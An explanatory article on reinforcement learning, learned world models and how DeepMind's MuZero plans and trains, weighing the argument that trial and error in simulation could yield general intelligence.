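# Reinforcement learning in simulated environments as a route to general intelligence: MuZero and the transfer of learned world models

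## What are reinforcement learning, simulated environments and world models?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error instead of being shown the right answers. It tries actions, receives a numerical score called reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have led to more of it. Because this takes many attempts, most training happens in simulated environments such as board games, video games and software models of robots. Some researchers hold that a program trained this way in a rich enough simulation could work out how its world behaves and become a general problem solver. They often point to MuZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2019. It reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and record scores on a set of Atari video games, although its designers had not given it the rules.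 Whether that result supports the larger claim depends on what such a program learns about its world and how far that knowledge carries over to other worlds.

### Actions, rewards and values

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is what it acts in. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward (a single number) and a new observation. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even a robot's own motors. The reward belongs there too, since it defines the task. Designers must choose the reward carefully. A chess program should get +1 for a win and nothing for capturing pieces, because a program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces even if it loses the game.

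The formal version of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), called the dynamics, which gives the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that could affect the future. A single picture of a chessboard does not contain all of this information, because a draw can depend on moves made much earlier. This is why MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), was given the last 100 board states in chess.

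The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent receives the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2 before the episode ends. The return is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2. The same rewards would give a return of −1 if γ were 0, because only the first would count, and 12 if γ were 1. Practical systems tend to use values near 1. MuZero used 0.997 on Atari games, so a reward 100 steps away kept about three quarters of its value.

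A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy. A state's value can differ from the immediate reward, as in a five-by-five grid that Sutton and Barto use as an example. The agent moves at random and gets a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move from one special square gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom row. With γ at 0.9, the special square has a value of only 8.8, because an agent moving at random from the bottom row will probably hit the edge. The landing square has a value of −1.3, and 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3) is about 8.8. In general, a state's value equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and many learning methods work by adjusting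 value estimates until they satisfy it.

### Learning with and without a model

Another example from the same chapter, a robot that collects empty cans, illustrates two ways to learn. The robot's battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for people to bring them or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. Searching finds the most cans, but if the battery is low, searching sometimes drains it completely. Somebody then has to rescue the robot, which receives a reward of −3.

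A model-free learner keeps a running estimate of the return that has followed each choice in each battery state, and favors the choice with the highest estimate. It does not represent why searching on a low battery turns out badly. A model-based learner estimates the dynamics, which here are how often such a search ends in a rescue and what reward follows each outcome. It can then plan, which means using the model to compare courses of action before taking any of them. If the owner raised the penalty for a rescue from 3 to 30 and entered the new figure in the model, the model-based learner could compute a new policy at once. The model-free learner would have to run its battery flat a few more times before its estimates reflected the new penalty.

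Models appeal to people interested in transfer. *World Models* (2026), a recent survey, adds that a model lets an agent get more out of each piece of real experience. The survey identifies model bias as the characteristic weakness, because plans made with a model go wrong where the model is wrong. Errors can also build up when a model predicts many steps ahead from its own predictions. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, before MuZero, model-free agents held the best results on Atari games, while programs that looked ahead with a perfect simulator dominated chess and Go.

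A simulator is a program written to reproduce or imitate an environment. Examples include the rules of Go in code, an emulator of the Atari console and a physics engine for a robot arm. An agent can act in a simulator to gather experience. It can also use the simulator while planning, to see what would follow from a move it has not made. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, did both. It learned no model, but *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), another survey, defines the term broadly enough to include it. MuZero plans with a model it has learned, and the only outside help it gets is the list of legal moves in the position actually on the board. The phrase "without the rules" therefore describes its planning, since the game program still enforces the rules on every move MuZero makes.

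Simulators are popular for training because they are fast and an agent's mistakes do no physical damage. MuZero's largest Atari runs each used 20 billion frames, equal to more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second, and took 12 hours. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) judged that the algorithms of the time often needed too much experience, and were too unsafe, to learn while deployed in the real world without extensive training beforehand.

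### What a learned model predicts

Learned world models differ in what they predict. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the player might turn left to eat a pellet with a ghost close behind.

A model of full observations predicts every pixel of the next picture, including the maze walls and the score counter. SimPLe, the best model-based Atari agent before MuZero, used this kind of model. Anyone can check such a model by looking at the pictures it predicts, but it uses much of its capacity on details that don't affect play. Schrittwieser and colleagues also regard planning at the level of pixels as computationally intractable in large problems.

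A latent-state model compresses the picture into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next list. Training still ties the numbers to what the agent sees, for instance by requiring a second network to redraw the picture from them. *Evolutionary Planning in Latent Space* (2020) contrasts how several such systems used their models. World Models, an early system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, learned its model from play that was random at first and used it to train a small policy. PlaNet planned with its model while acting. Dreamer kept PlaNet's model but went back to training a policy inside it.

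The third option is to predict only rewards and values. In the Ms. Pac-Man example, such a model would output the points for the pellet and the total still to come, which the ghost has just reduced. MuZero's model is of this kind, though it also predicts a policy. The network still represents the current situation as a list of numbers, but its training doesn't require those numbers to describe a maze, a ghost or anything else on the screen. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) sorts systems by this difference. World Models, PlaNet and Dreamer are trained to minimise error in predicting future states, whereas MuZero and a relative called TreeQN are trained to minimise error on the reinforcement learning objective itself. A model that gets rewards and values right, whatever else it gets wrong, is called value equivalent. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues at DeepMind defended this approach in *MuZero*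 (2020), writing that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of raindrops. However, a model fitted to one set of rewards may have discarded information that a different task needs.

These kinds of model overlap. PlaNet plans over latent states but learns them by reconstructing images, and the 2019 MuZero paper groups it with the models of full observations.

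### From AlphaGo to MuZero

MuZero was the last in a series of DeepMind programs that relied on progressively less human help. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first, AlphaGo. DeepMind trained its network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. They then improved the network through self-play, in which it played earlier versions of itself, and combined it with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that builds a tree of possible continuations and spends most effort on the promising ones. AlphaGo used the rules of Go to build this tree. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. AlphaGo Zero was also given the rules but learned without human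 games, starting from random moves and playing 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that it then defeated the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to 0. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) presents AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi, again with the rules supplied. In 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. MuZero kept the tree search but replaced the supplied rules with a learned model. It matched AlphaZero in all three board games and also played 57 Atari games.

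### Four kinds of transfer

All of these results measure how well an agent does on the tasks it trained on. Kirk and colleagues point out that much reinforcement learning research, including work on Atari, tests agents in exactly the environment they trained in. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, researchers normally keep training and test data separate. Policies that have seen only their training environment often fail on slightly altered levels.

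In transfer, an agent uses what it learned in one setting to do better in another. The difficulty depends on what differs between the two settings.

| Transfer to | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layouts (procedural generalisation) | Arrangement and appearance | The logic of the game and its goal | A maze with the walls moved |
| New goals (task generalisation) | The reward | The dynamics and appearance | Pushing an object after learning to pick objects up |
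| New games or dynamics | How actions take effect, and often the goal and the available actions too | Sometimes very little | Shogi after chess |
| The physical world (sim-to-real) | Dynamics, observations and starting states | Usually the goal | A real robot arm after a simulated one |

The definitions of procedural and task generalisation follow *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021), which tested MuZero on both. For new layouts it used Procgen, a suite of 16 Atari-like games in which a random seed generates each level, so an agent can train on a few hundred levels and then face unseen ones. For new goals it used Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Unlike new layouts, new goals often require giving the agent some indication of the goal, because otherwise no single policy could succeed at all of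 them.

Kirk and colleagues describe such tests in one mathematical framework. Each level or task has a context, such as a random seed or the friction of a floor, which stays fixed during an episode and determines the starting states, dynamics, observations and rewards. Researchers train an agent on some contexts, test it on others, and call the difference in average return the generalisation gap. The gap can mislead on its own, because an agent that acts at random will usually have a gap of zero. The framework assumes that the available actions never change, so it doesn't cover transfer from chess to Go.

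The evidence on the four kinds is uneven. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state, which includes the layout, and 29 vary the appearance, but only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics. This is largely because changing the layout or appearance of a simulated world takes less work than building one whose physics can change.

Tests also differ in whether the agent may keep learning. A zero-shot test allows no further training in the new setting. In a fine-tuning test, the agent trains further there, and researchers check whether it learns faster, or ends up performing better, than an agent that starts from random weights. An agent can fail a zero-shot test and still have learned something that speeds up its later training.

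### General algorithms and general agents

The word "general" in the title of the AlphaZero paper refers to the algorithm. Silver and colleagues used the same network architecture and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, changing only the exploration noise and the learning-rate schedule. But they trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, which took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The chess network cannot play Go, and nothing it learned shortened the Go network's training.

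A general algorithm is a procedure that researchers can rerun on many tasks, while a general agent is one trained system that can do many tasks. MuZero is a general algorithm. DeepMind trained it separately on each Atari game, so its 57 scores come from 57 agents, each with its own model of its own game. The hope that simulation will produce a general problem solver is a hope for a single agent. Extending MuZero's results to such an agent requires a further argument, for example that the same procedure, run in one sufficiently varied world, would give a single network the combined range of those 57 agents.

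## Why might trial and error in a simulation produce general intelligence?

The argument that one agent, trained in one sufficiently varied simulation, could become a general problem solver has four premises. Any of them could be false even if the others are true, and different kinds of evidence test different premises.

1. To earn as much reward as possible in a rich enough environment, an agent needs most of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. Theorems about whether a successful agent must have learned how its world works test this premise, and so do studies of what MuZero's model represents.
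2. Learning algorithms can find behaviour that has those abilities, and can do so with a feasible amount of experience. The evidence here includes MuZero's results in games and comparisons between systems that start from scratch and systems that start from human data.
3. A simulation can supply experience that is varied enough as well as plentiful enough. Experiments that train a single agent across many simulated worlds test this.
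4. What the agent learns in the simulation still works outside it. New levels, goals and games provide a mild test, and physical robots a harder one.

The argument also has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the agent learns everything from its own experience, without human games, text or demonstrations. In the weak version, the agent may start from human data but then improves mainly through experience. A system that first trains on text from the internet and then improves by practising mathematics is evidence only for the weak version.

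### A formula for general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at DeepMind, proposed a formal definition of general intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In words, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which this total can never exceed 1, which removes the need for a discount factor. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits. The sum runs over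 every such environment whose behaviour a computer could in principle reproduce.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives simple environments more weight, so an agent scores well by doing reasonably well in many of them and gains little from excelling in one complicated environment. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. By the same reasoning, MuZero's trained Go network would get a low score. The MuZero algorithm should do a good deal better if it is treated as an agent that learns from scratch in each new environment.

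The measure is hard to apply because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on an approximation but acknowledged that building a usable test from the definition is not straightforward. The measure's weights also rest on Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Anyone who shares that doubt could choose other weights, which might rank the same agents differently.

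### Many abilities from one reward

Legg and Hutter's definition involves a vast collection of environments. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward, and that a single reward in a single complex environment could be enough to produce general intelligence. The paper's four authors include David Silver, who worked on the programs from AlphaGo to MuZero, and Richard Sutton, the textbook author.

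"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them and remember where they are. It may also need to bluff about its hiding places so that other squirrels don't steal from them. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence all come from the one goal. The paper also suggests that the choice of goal may not matter much. Suppose an agent receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, invent new technology or set up a pebble-collecting company.

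Their main evidence from actual programs comes from Go. Researchers had previously split the game into parts such as openings, shapes, tactics and endgames, used different methods for them, and struggled to fit the parts together. AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learned all of these skills as a unified whole. This supports the first premise well within Go, but the step from there to language or social intelligence rests on the thought experiments.

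The environment's complexity also has to affect the agent's reward. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent there doesn't need to learn anything. Shortcuts could also reduce what an agent needs to learn. For example, a pebble collector that starts next to a machine producing round pebbles has little reason to learn about tides.

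Some critics think the hypothesis has too little content to be worth testing. Herbert Roitblat, writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that Silver and colleagues repeat the claim instead of offering specific evidence. One version of this complaint is that the hypothesis is trivially true, since a designer can get any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. Silver and colleagues accept this point but make a stronger claim, that the abilities will appear without anyone rewarding them directly and that many different rewards will produce similar abilities. This claim could be wrong, since researchers could train some agents to collect pebbles and others to avoid injury in the same world and find that the two groups had little in common.

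The complaint that the hypothesis is untestable is harder to answer. The hypothesis concerns a "good" agent, which may use undiscovered algorithms, in a rich environment, and Silver and colleagues don't specify how rich it must be. If a trained agent turns out to be narrow, a defender can always blame the algorithm or the environment. Slides from a 2025 course at McGill University describe the paper as a thought experiment, which seems fair for the hypothesis in its general form. But Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence. Researchers can test this conjecture for a particular algorithm and environment, although one failure would not refute it for others.

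### Can one number express every goal?

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) raised another objection, disputing that a scalar reward, meaning a single number, is sufficient for intelligence. People often pursue several goals at once, such as keeping a house warm and keeping the heating bill down. To combine these goals into a single number, the designer has to decide beforehand how much money a given amount of warmth is worth. Silver and colleagues had argued that one number can represent weighted combinations of goals and different attitudes to risk and delay.

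Some goals can't be expressed as a single numerical reward if that reward can depend only on the present situation. Course slides from McGill University refer to research on this limit, which a small example can demonstrate. Suppose an agent walks through two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and has to press the same colour in both. The designer sets a reward for each button in each room, four numbers in all. For the task to work, red–red and blue–blue must each earn more than either mixed sequence, so the two matching sequences together must earn more than the two mixed sequences together. But each pair of sequences uses every button exactly once, so the two totals are equal, and no choice of the four numbers can work. The problem disappears if the reward in the second room can depend on what the agent did in the first. The environments in *Reward is enough* allow this because their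 responses can depend on the whole history of the interaction.

The first premise requires only that some rewards call for a wide range of abilities, not that every goal have a matching reward. Silver and colleagues make the same distinction. They tell readers not to confuse their own idea with the older one that rewards can represent all goals, which they call the "reward hypothesis".

The objection matters more for whether the agent would be useful. An agent that became brilliant at collecting pebbles might not help a person with anything else. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that a single fixed reward doesn't seem to give users a general-purpose system they can steer. They suggest a second neural network that works out the reward from the user's goal and measurements of the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours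 of sleep and steps walked, and the user's feedback would correct it over time. The agent would still receive one number at each step, but people would help determine what that number measured. Silver and Sutton warn that this doesn't guarantee that the agent's goals will match what people want.

### Finding the abilities by trial and error

An agent may need an ability to succeed in a world but have no realistic chance of learning it there. In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they acknowledge that people can construct environments in which learning fails.

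One difficulty is that a reward carries very little information. A Go player that loses after 200 moves learns that something went wrong, but not which move was to blame. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview with a robotics researcher who has been rebuilding AlphaGo, compares two ways of dealing with this "credit assignment problem". When a language model trains on whether its final answer was right, a simple learning method has to work out which of perhaps 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) made the difference. AlphaGo's tree search suggests a better action at every move, so the network can learn from each position. But this search has to predict where each move leads. AlphaGo could use the rules of Go, while an agent in an unfamiliar world would have to learn a model first.

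Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can learn from much more than its reward. It can learn to predict its next observations, estimate the value of situations long before the outcome, and watch what other agents do. All of these give it feedback at every step. Silver and colleagues leave open how much experience is enough.

Evolution is the usual reason for optimism. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) calls it an existence proof because a very simple process, acting on very simple organisms, eventually produced the human mind. He concedes that evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation, and he aims to capture what made it work without needing a computer the size of a planet. Evolution is therefore good evidence that some process of trial and error can produce general intelligence, but we can infer little from it about whether anyone has enough computing power to run one.

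Animals inherit some knowledge through evolution, which also complicates comparing them with artificial agents. Silver and colleagues give the example of a newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. They use it to explain why some knowledge has to be innate, and they say that designers can supply such knowledge to artificial agents. If nobody does, an agent that starts from random weights has to learn what a child inherits as well as what a child learns, so the short time in which a child learns is a poor guide to how long the agent would need.

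Clune proposes automating both parts. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would have an outer process that searches for good network designs and learning methods, and inner agents that use them to learn individual tasks. The outer process need not imitate evolution, and the agents it produced would ideally learn new tasks quickly. Clune points out that learned methods replaced hand-designed ones in computer vision once researchers had enough data and computing power, and he expects the same to happen to the design of AI itself. In 2019 he thought this approach was more likely than hand-building to produce general AI first, but said he was highly uncertain. Training the outer process takes a lot of computing power because each test of a learning method involves training agents on many tasks.

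### Worlds that contain only what their makers wrote

Fast simulators solve part of the problem of giving an agent enough experience. But a simulator contains only the rules its makers wrote, so some people doubt that an agent inside it could learn anything its makers didn't already know.

The rules of a simulation can have consequences that its makers don't know about, and an agent can discover them by trial and error. The rules of Go are short, yet AlphaZero found strategies that, according to Silver and Sutton, changed how people play. Mathematics is an even better example. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with around 100,000 formal proofs derived from human work, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with software that checks proofs. A proof that this software accepts during training is a real proof,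 so there was no gap between AlphaProof's training environment and mathematics itself. In most subjects there is a gap. An agent in a simulated laboratory could find surprising results of the chemistry that its makers programmed, but it could not discover a reaction that they left out.

A narrower form of the objection still holds, and Clune makes it himself. In self-play the opponent keeps improving, so the agent always has something new to learn, but the rest of the world stays the same. He argues that no amount of self-play in Go or virtual soccer will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. He proposes having an algorithm generate the worlds as well.

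POET is a small-scale example of a program that creates new training tasks as its learners improve. It trains simulated walking robots on obstacle courses, starting with one robot on an easy course. When the robot does well enough, POET makes a slightly altered copy of the course, perhaps with a wider gap or a taller tree stump. It discards new courses that are far too hard or too easy for its current robots. A copy of the best available robot then starts training on each new course. Robots can also move between courses, and in many cases a robot from another course eventually did much better than the one that had got stuck there. But POET could change only the hills, gaps and stumps. It could not produce a door or a game of chess, so its designers had still set the limits of what a robot could learn.

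Clune coined the term "Darwin Complete" for a system that could generate any possible learning environment, and suggested building one from neural networks. Such a system would escape the limits of POET, but its makers would have to decide which worlds were worth generating. Clune had no settled answer. Rewarding the system for producing agents with high scores on an IQ test would not work at first, because the early agents would all score zero and their scores would be no evidence of which worlds were helping. He also considered allowing only worlds that obey physics like ours. This would shrink the search and make the agents' skills more relevant to reality, but the makers would again be writing the rules.

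People are particularly hard to simulate. Many of the examples in *Reward is enough* take place in the human world, where the pebble collector can persuade people to help and a kitchen robot can encourage children to make less mess. The makers of a simulated beach would have to add the people, and making them realistic would probably require human data, which the strong version rules out. The alternative is to hope that a population of agents develops its own language and culture, a possibility that Clune raises. But there is no reason to expect that language to be English, so the agents would still have to learn ours.

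Sutton co-wrote *Reward is enough* but is sceptical of simulators. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode about Sutton's new company Oak Lab, the two describe what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the real world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent learns is therefore only an approximation, which it needs to keep updating. For this reason, Sutton wants agents to learn continually from real experience.

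### From simulation to experience of the real world

*Reward is enough* gives limited support to the fourth premise, that learning carries over to reality, because Silver and colleagues treat generalisation as something that happens within one environment. In their example, a fruit-eating animal comes across new trees every day and may also face injury or drought. Its reward depends on applying past experience to these new situations. But an agent that trains in a simulator before moving to the real world gets no reward during training for being ready for conditions that the simulator never includes. Varying the simulated worlds might prepare it for some of them, but experiments would have to show this.

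Reinforcement learning agents had mastered backgammon, Go, poker, StarCraft II and many other tasks in simulators by 2025, but Silver and Sutton acknowledge that these agents "did not leap the gap" to reality. They attribute this to the difference between closed problems, each with one precisely defined reward, and open-ended problems with many rewards that seem ill defined. Language models trained on human text proved far more general, and most of the field moved to them.

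Silver and Sutton propose combining that breadth with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself. Agents would act in the world through computer interfaces, sensors and laboratory equipment, and keep learning over months or years. Their rewards would come from measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring agent or tensile strength for an agent that designs materials. Silver and Sutton call these grounded rewards and contrast them with a human expert's opinion of an untested answer. An agent trained on such opinions can't benefit from an idea that is better than the expert realises.

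This plan largely avoids the need for the fourth premise, because the agent learns in the world where it will work. But it also gives up many of the advantages of simulators. Silver and Sutton point out that real trials of a new drug take time, however good the agent that designed it, and suggest that this could slow progress. An agent can partly avoid this delay by using a world model learned from real experience, provided that it corrects the model whenever the predictions fail.

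*Welcome to the Era of Experience* states the weak version. It predicts that experience will far exceed human data in scale, but it doesn't insist that agents do without human data, and AlphaProof, one of its leading examples, began with human proofs. The paper argued that human data in mathematics, coding and science was close to its limit as a source of improvement. Even if that is right, it supports adding experience to human data, not discarding the human data.

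### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue the strong version. According to Fortune (2026), the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed investment (a company's first major round of funding) to date. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver considers large language models fundamentally limited because they depend on human knowledge.

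In a June 2026 press release about a computing deal with Google Cloud, Ineffable Intelligence said it aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, from basic motor skills to major intellectual breakthroughs. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for Sequoia, one of the company's investors, says the system will have no pre-training and will not learn by imitation. It is meant to learn in a simulated world built to teach it, so the quality of the simulation is central to the plan.

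The strong version excludes learning from examples of how humans act, speak or solve problems, but it would still depend on human knowledge. Someone has to write or train the simulator, and a good physics engine draws on centuries of human science. The people who build the simulated world also choose the rewards.

The company does not appear to have published any experimental results, and news about it up to September 2026 concerned funding, computers and staff. The investment is a sign of confidence in Silver and his record, but it isn't evidence for any of the premises. An agent that trained without human examples and then solved a wide range of practical problems outside its simulator would be a clear success. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the learning algorithm, the simulated world or the move to reality could each be the cause.

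## How does MuZero learn to plan in a game whose rules it is not given?

DeepMind published MuZero's method in detail, including pseudocode, while Ineffable Intelligence has yet to show how its system would learn. MuZero starts with random weights. It repeatedly plays games, searching with its learned model before each move, and trains the model on a store of recent games. A better model makes the search more accurate, and the search results become training data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this coupling of planning and learning as one reason MuZero is important.

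### The three functions

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move, to list the legal moves there, and to recognise the end of the game. In MuZero a neural network does all of this. Schrittwieser and colleagues divide the network into three functions:

- The representation function, h, turns recent observations into a latent state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
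- The dynamics function, g, takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function, f, takes a latent state and outputs a policy and a value: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

The superscript k counts imagined steps, so s⁰ stands for the real present and s² for the situation after two imagined actions.

Suppose MuZero is playing Ms. Pac-Man and evaluates going left and then up. First, the function h compresses the last 32 frames and actions into a 6-by-6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. Then the function g combines this grid with the action "left", predicts the points that Ms. Pac-Man will gain, and outputs a new grid. From the new grid, the function f estimates how promising each next action is and how many points are still to come. To simulate going up, MuZero applies g again, this time to the new grid and the action "up".

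### Choosing a move

Before each move, MuZero runs h once and then uses g and f to grow a tree of possible futures. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation follows one path through the tree from the present situation until it reaches an action that the search has not tried at that point in the tree. MuZero then calls g and f once each to add the resulting situation to the tree. It adds up the predicted rewards along the path and the value at the end, discounting later ones, and uses the total to update its estimate for every action on the path.

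At each step along the path, MuZero takes the action with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have taken this action so far. P is the probability that f gave the action before any search. N is the total number of visits to all the actions available at this point, and n is the number of visits to this one. The second part of the score is a bonus for actions with a high P and few visits. The factor c, which sets the size of the bonus, starts at 1.25 and grows slowly, to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

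For example, suppose there are two actions. Action a has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.8 and 8 visits, and action b has a Q of 0.45, a P of 0.2 and 1 visit. The visits total 9, and the square root of 9 is 3.

- Action a scores 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 3/9 = 0.833.
- Action b scores 0.45 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.825.

MuZero tries a. If the result is again 0.50, Q stays the same, but a now has 9 visits out of 10, and its score drops to 0.816. The score of b rises to 0.845 because the total visit count has grown while b's has not, so MuZero tries b next. If b returns 0.45 as before, its score falls to 0.726 and the search goes back to a. The search therefore concentrates on the more promising action but still checks the other one occasionally.

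The rule needs Q to be on the same scale as the probabilities, which is a problem in Atari, where some games award single points and others thousands. MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values it has found in the current tree, so it doesn't have to be given each game's maximum score.

After the simulations, MuZero turns the visit counts into a new policy. If the search above stopped with 9 visits to action a and 2 to action b, the policy would give action a a probability of 82% and action b 18%. In Atari, MuZero picks its real action at random with these probabilities during the first half of training, so it often tries actions that look second best. Later it favours the most visited action more strongly, and by the last quarter of training, the same counts would lead it to choose action a 99.8% of the time.

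### Learning from its own games

MuZero stores the observations, actions and rewards from each game, along with the policy and value that the search produced at every move. In training, it picks a stored moment, t, and applies h to the observations up to that point. It then feeds g the next five actions that it actually took. This gives a prediction for the present and for each of K = 5 imagined steps, which MuZero can compare with what really happened. The loss, a number that measures the total error, is:

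lₜ(θ) = Σₖ₌₀⁵ lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₜᵏ) + Σₖ₌₀⁵ lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₜᵏ) + Σₖ₌₁⁵ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₜᵏ) + λ‖θ‖²

This is the version in the supplement by Schrittwieser and colleagues to the published paper. The first three terms measure the errors in policy, value and reward. The reward term starts at k = 1 because g predicts a reward only once there is an action. The last term discourages large weights (θ stands for all the weights in the network). The targets π, z and u come from the stored games:

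| Prediction | Target in board games | Target in Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, p | Share of search visits that each action received at that move (π) | The same |
| Value, v | Final result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss (z) | The next 10 rewards plus the search's value estimate 10 steps later, all discounted (z) |
| Reward, r | None, because only the final result counts | The reward that the game gave (u) |

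Suppose Ms. Pac-Man eats a 10-point pellet at each of the next ten steps, and the search then estimates another 500 points to come. With MuZero's discount factor of 0.997, the pellets contribute about 99 points to the value target and the estimate contributes about 485, for a total of 584. Most of this target is MuZero's own estimate, which may be badly wrong early in training. But the ten rewards are real, and repeated training gradually carries information about such rewards back to earlier moments in the game.

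The policy target also comes from MuZero itself. The search usually chooses better actions than f alone because it evaluates what might follow from each one. Training f to match the search's visit counts lets it approximate immediately what the search took 50 or 800 simulations to find, so the next search starts from a better estimate. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) contrasts this with methods that train a policy directly on what happened in the game.

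MuZero adjusts h, g and f together, so an error in the value predicted at the fifth step can change how h encodes the original observation. Training can therefore push h to keep a detail of the screen that affects rewards five steps later. Because no part of the loss compares a latent state with the real screen or board, h can drop any detail that never helps to predict rewards, values or policies.

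Schrittwieser and colleagues also developed MuZero Reanalyze, a version designed to learn more from a limited amount of play. It searches positions from old games again with its latest network and often finds better moves than the original search did. The new results supply the policy target in 80% of training updates. MuZero Reanalyze also trains on each stored position about twice on average, whereas the standard version uses about one in ten.

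### What DeepMind supplied

In the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*, David Silver described MuZero as the first system "able to build its own understanding of how the world works" and to use it for planning. What it had to work out for itself was narrower than this suggests. DeepMind provided:

- a fixed list of possible actions, such as the 18 combinations of joystick and button in Atari, or the 361 points and the option to pass in Go
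- the legal moves in the position actually on the board
- the rewards, meaning the result of a board game or the points in an Atari game
- a grid encoding of each board, and a separate encoding of moves that, in chess, marks the starting square, the target square and any promotion
- the search procedure and its settings, including the discount factor.

MuZero did not receive:

- the position that would follow from an imagined move
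- the legal moves in imagined positions
- any signal that an imagined game had ended, or who had won it
- examples of human play.

MuZero's search can therefore include illegal moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that this causes little trouble, because illegal moves never occur in its training games and f quickly learns to give them very low probabilities. The search can also continue past checkmate, where the network learns to keep predicting the same final result.

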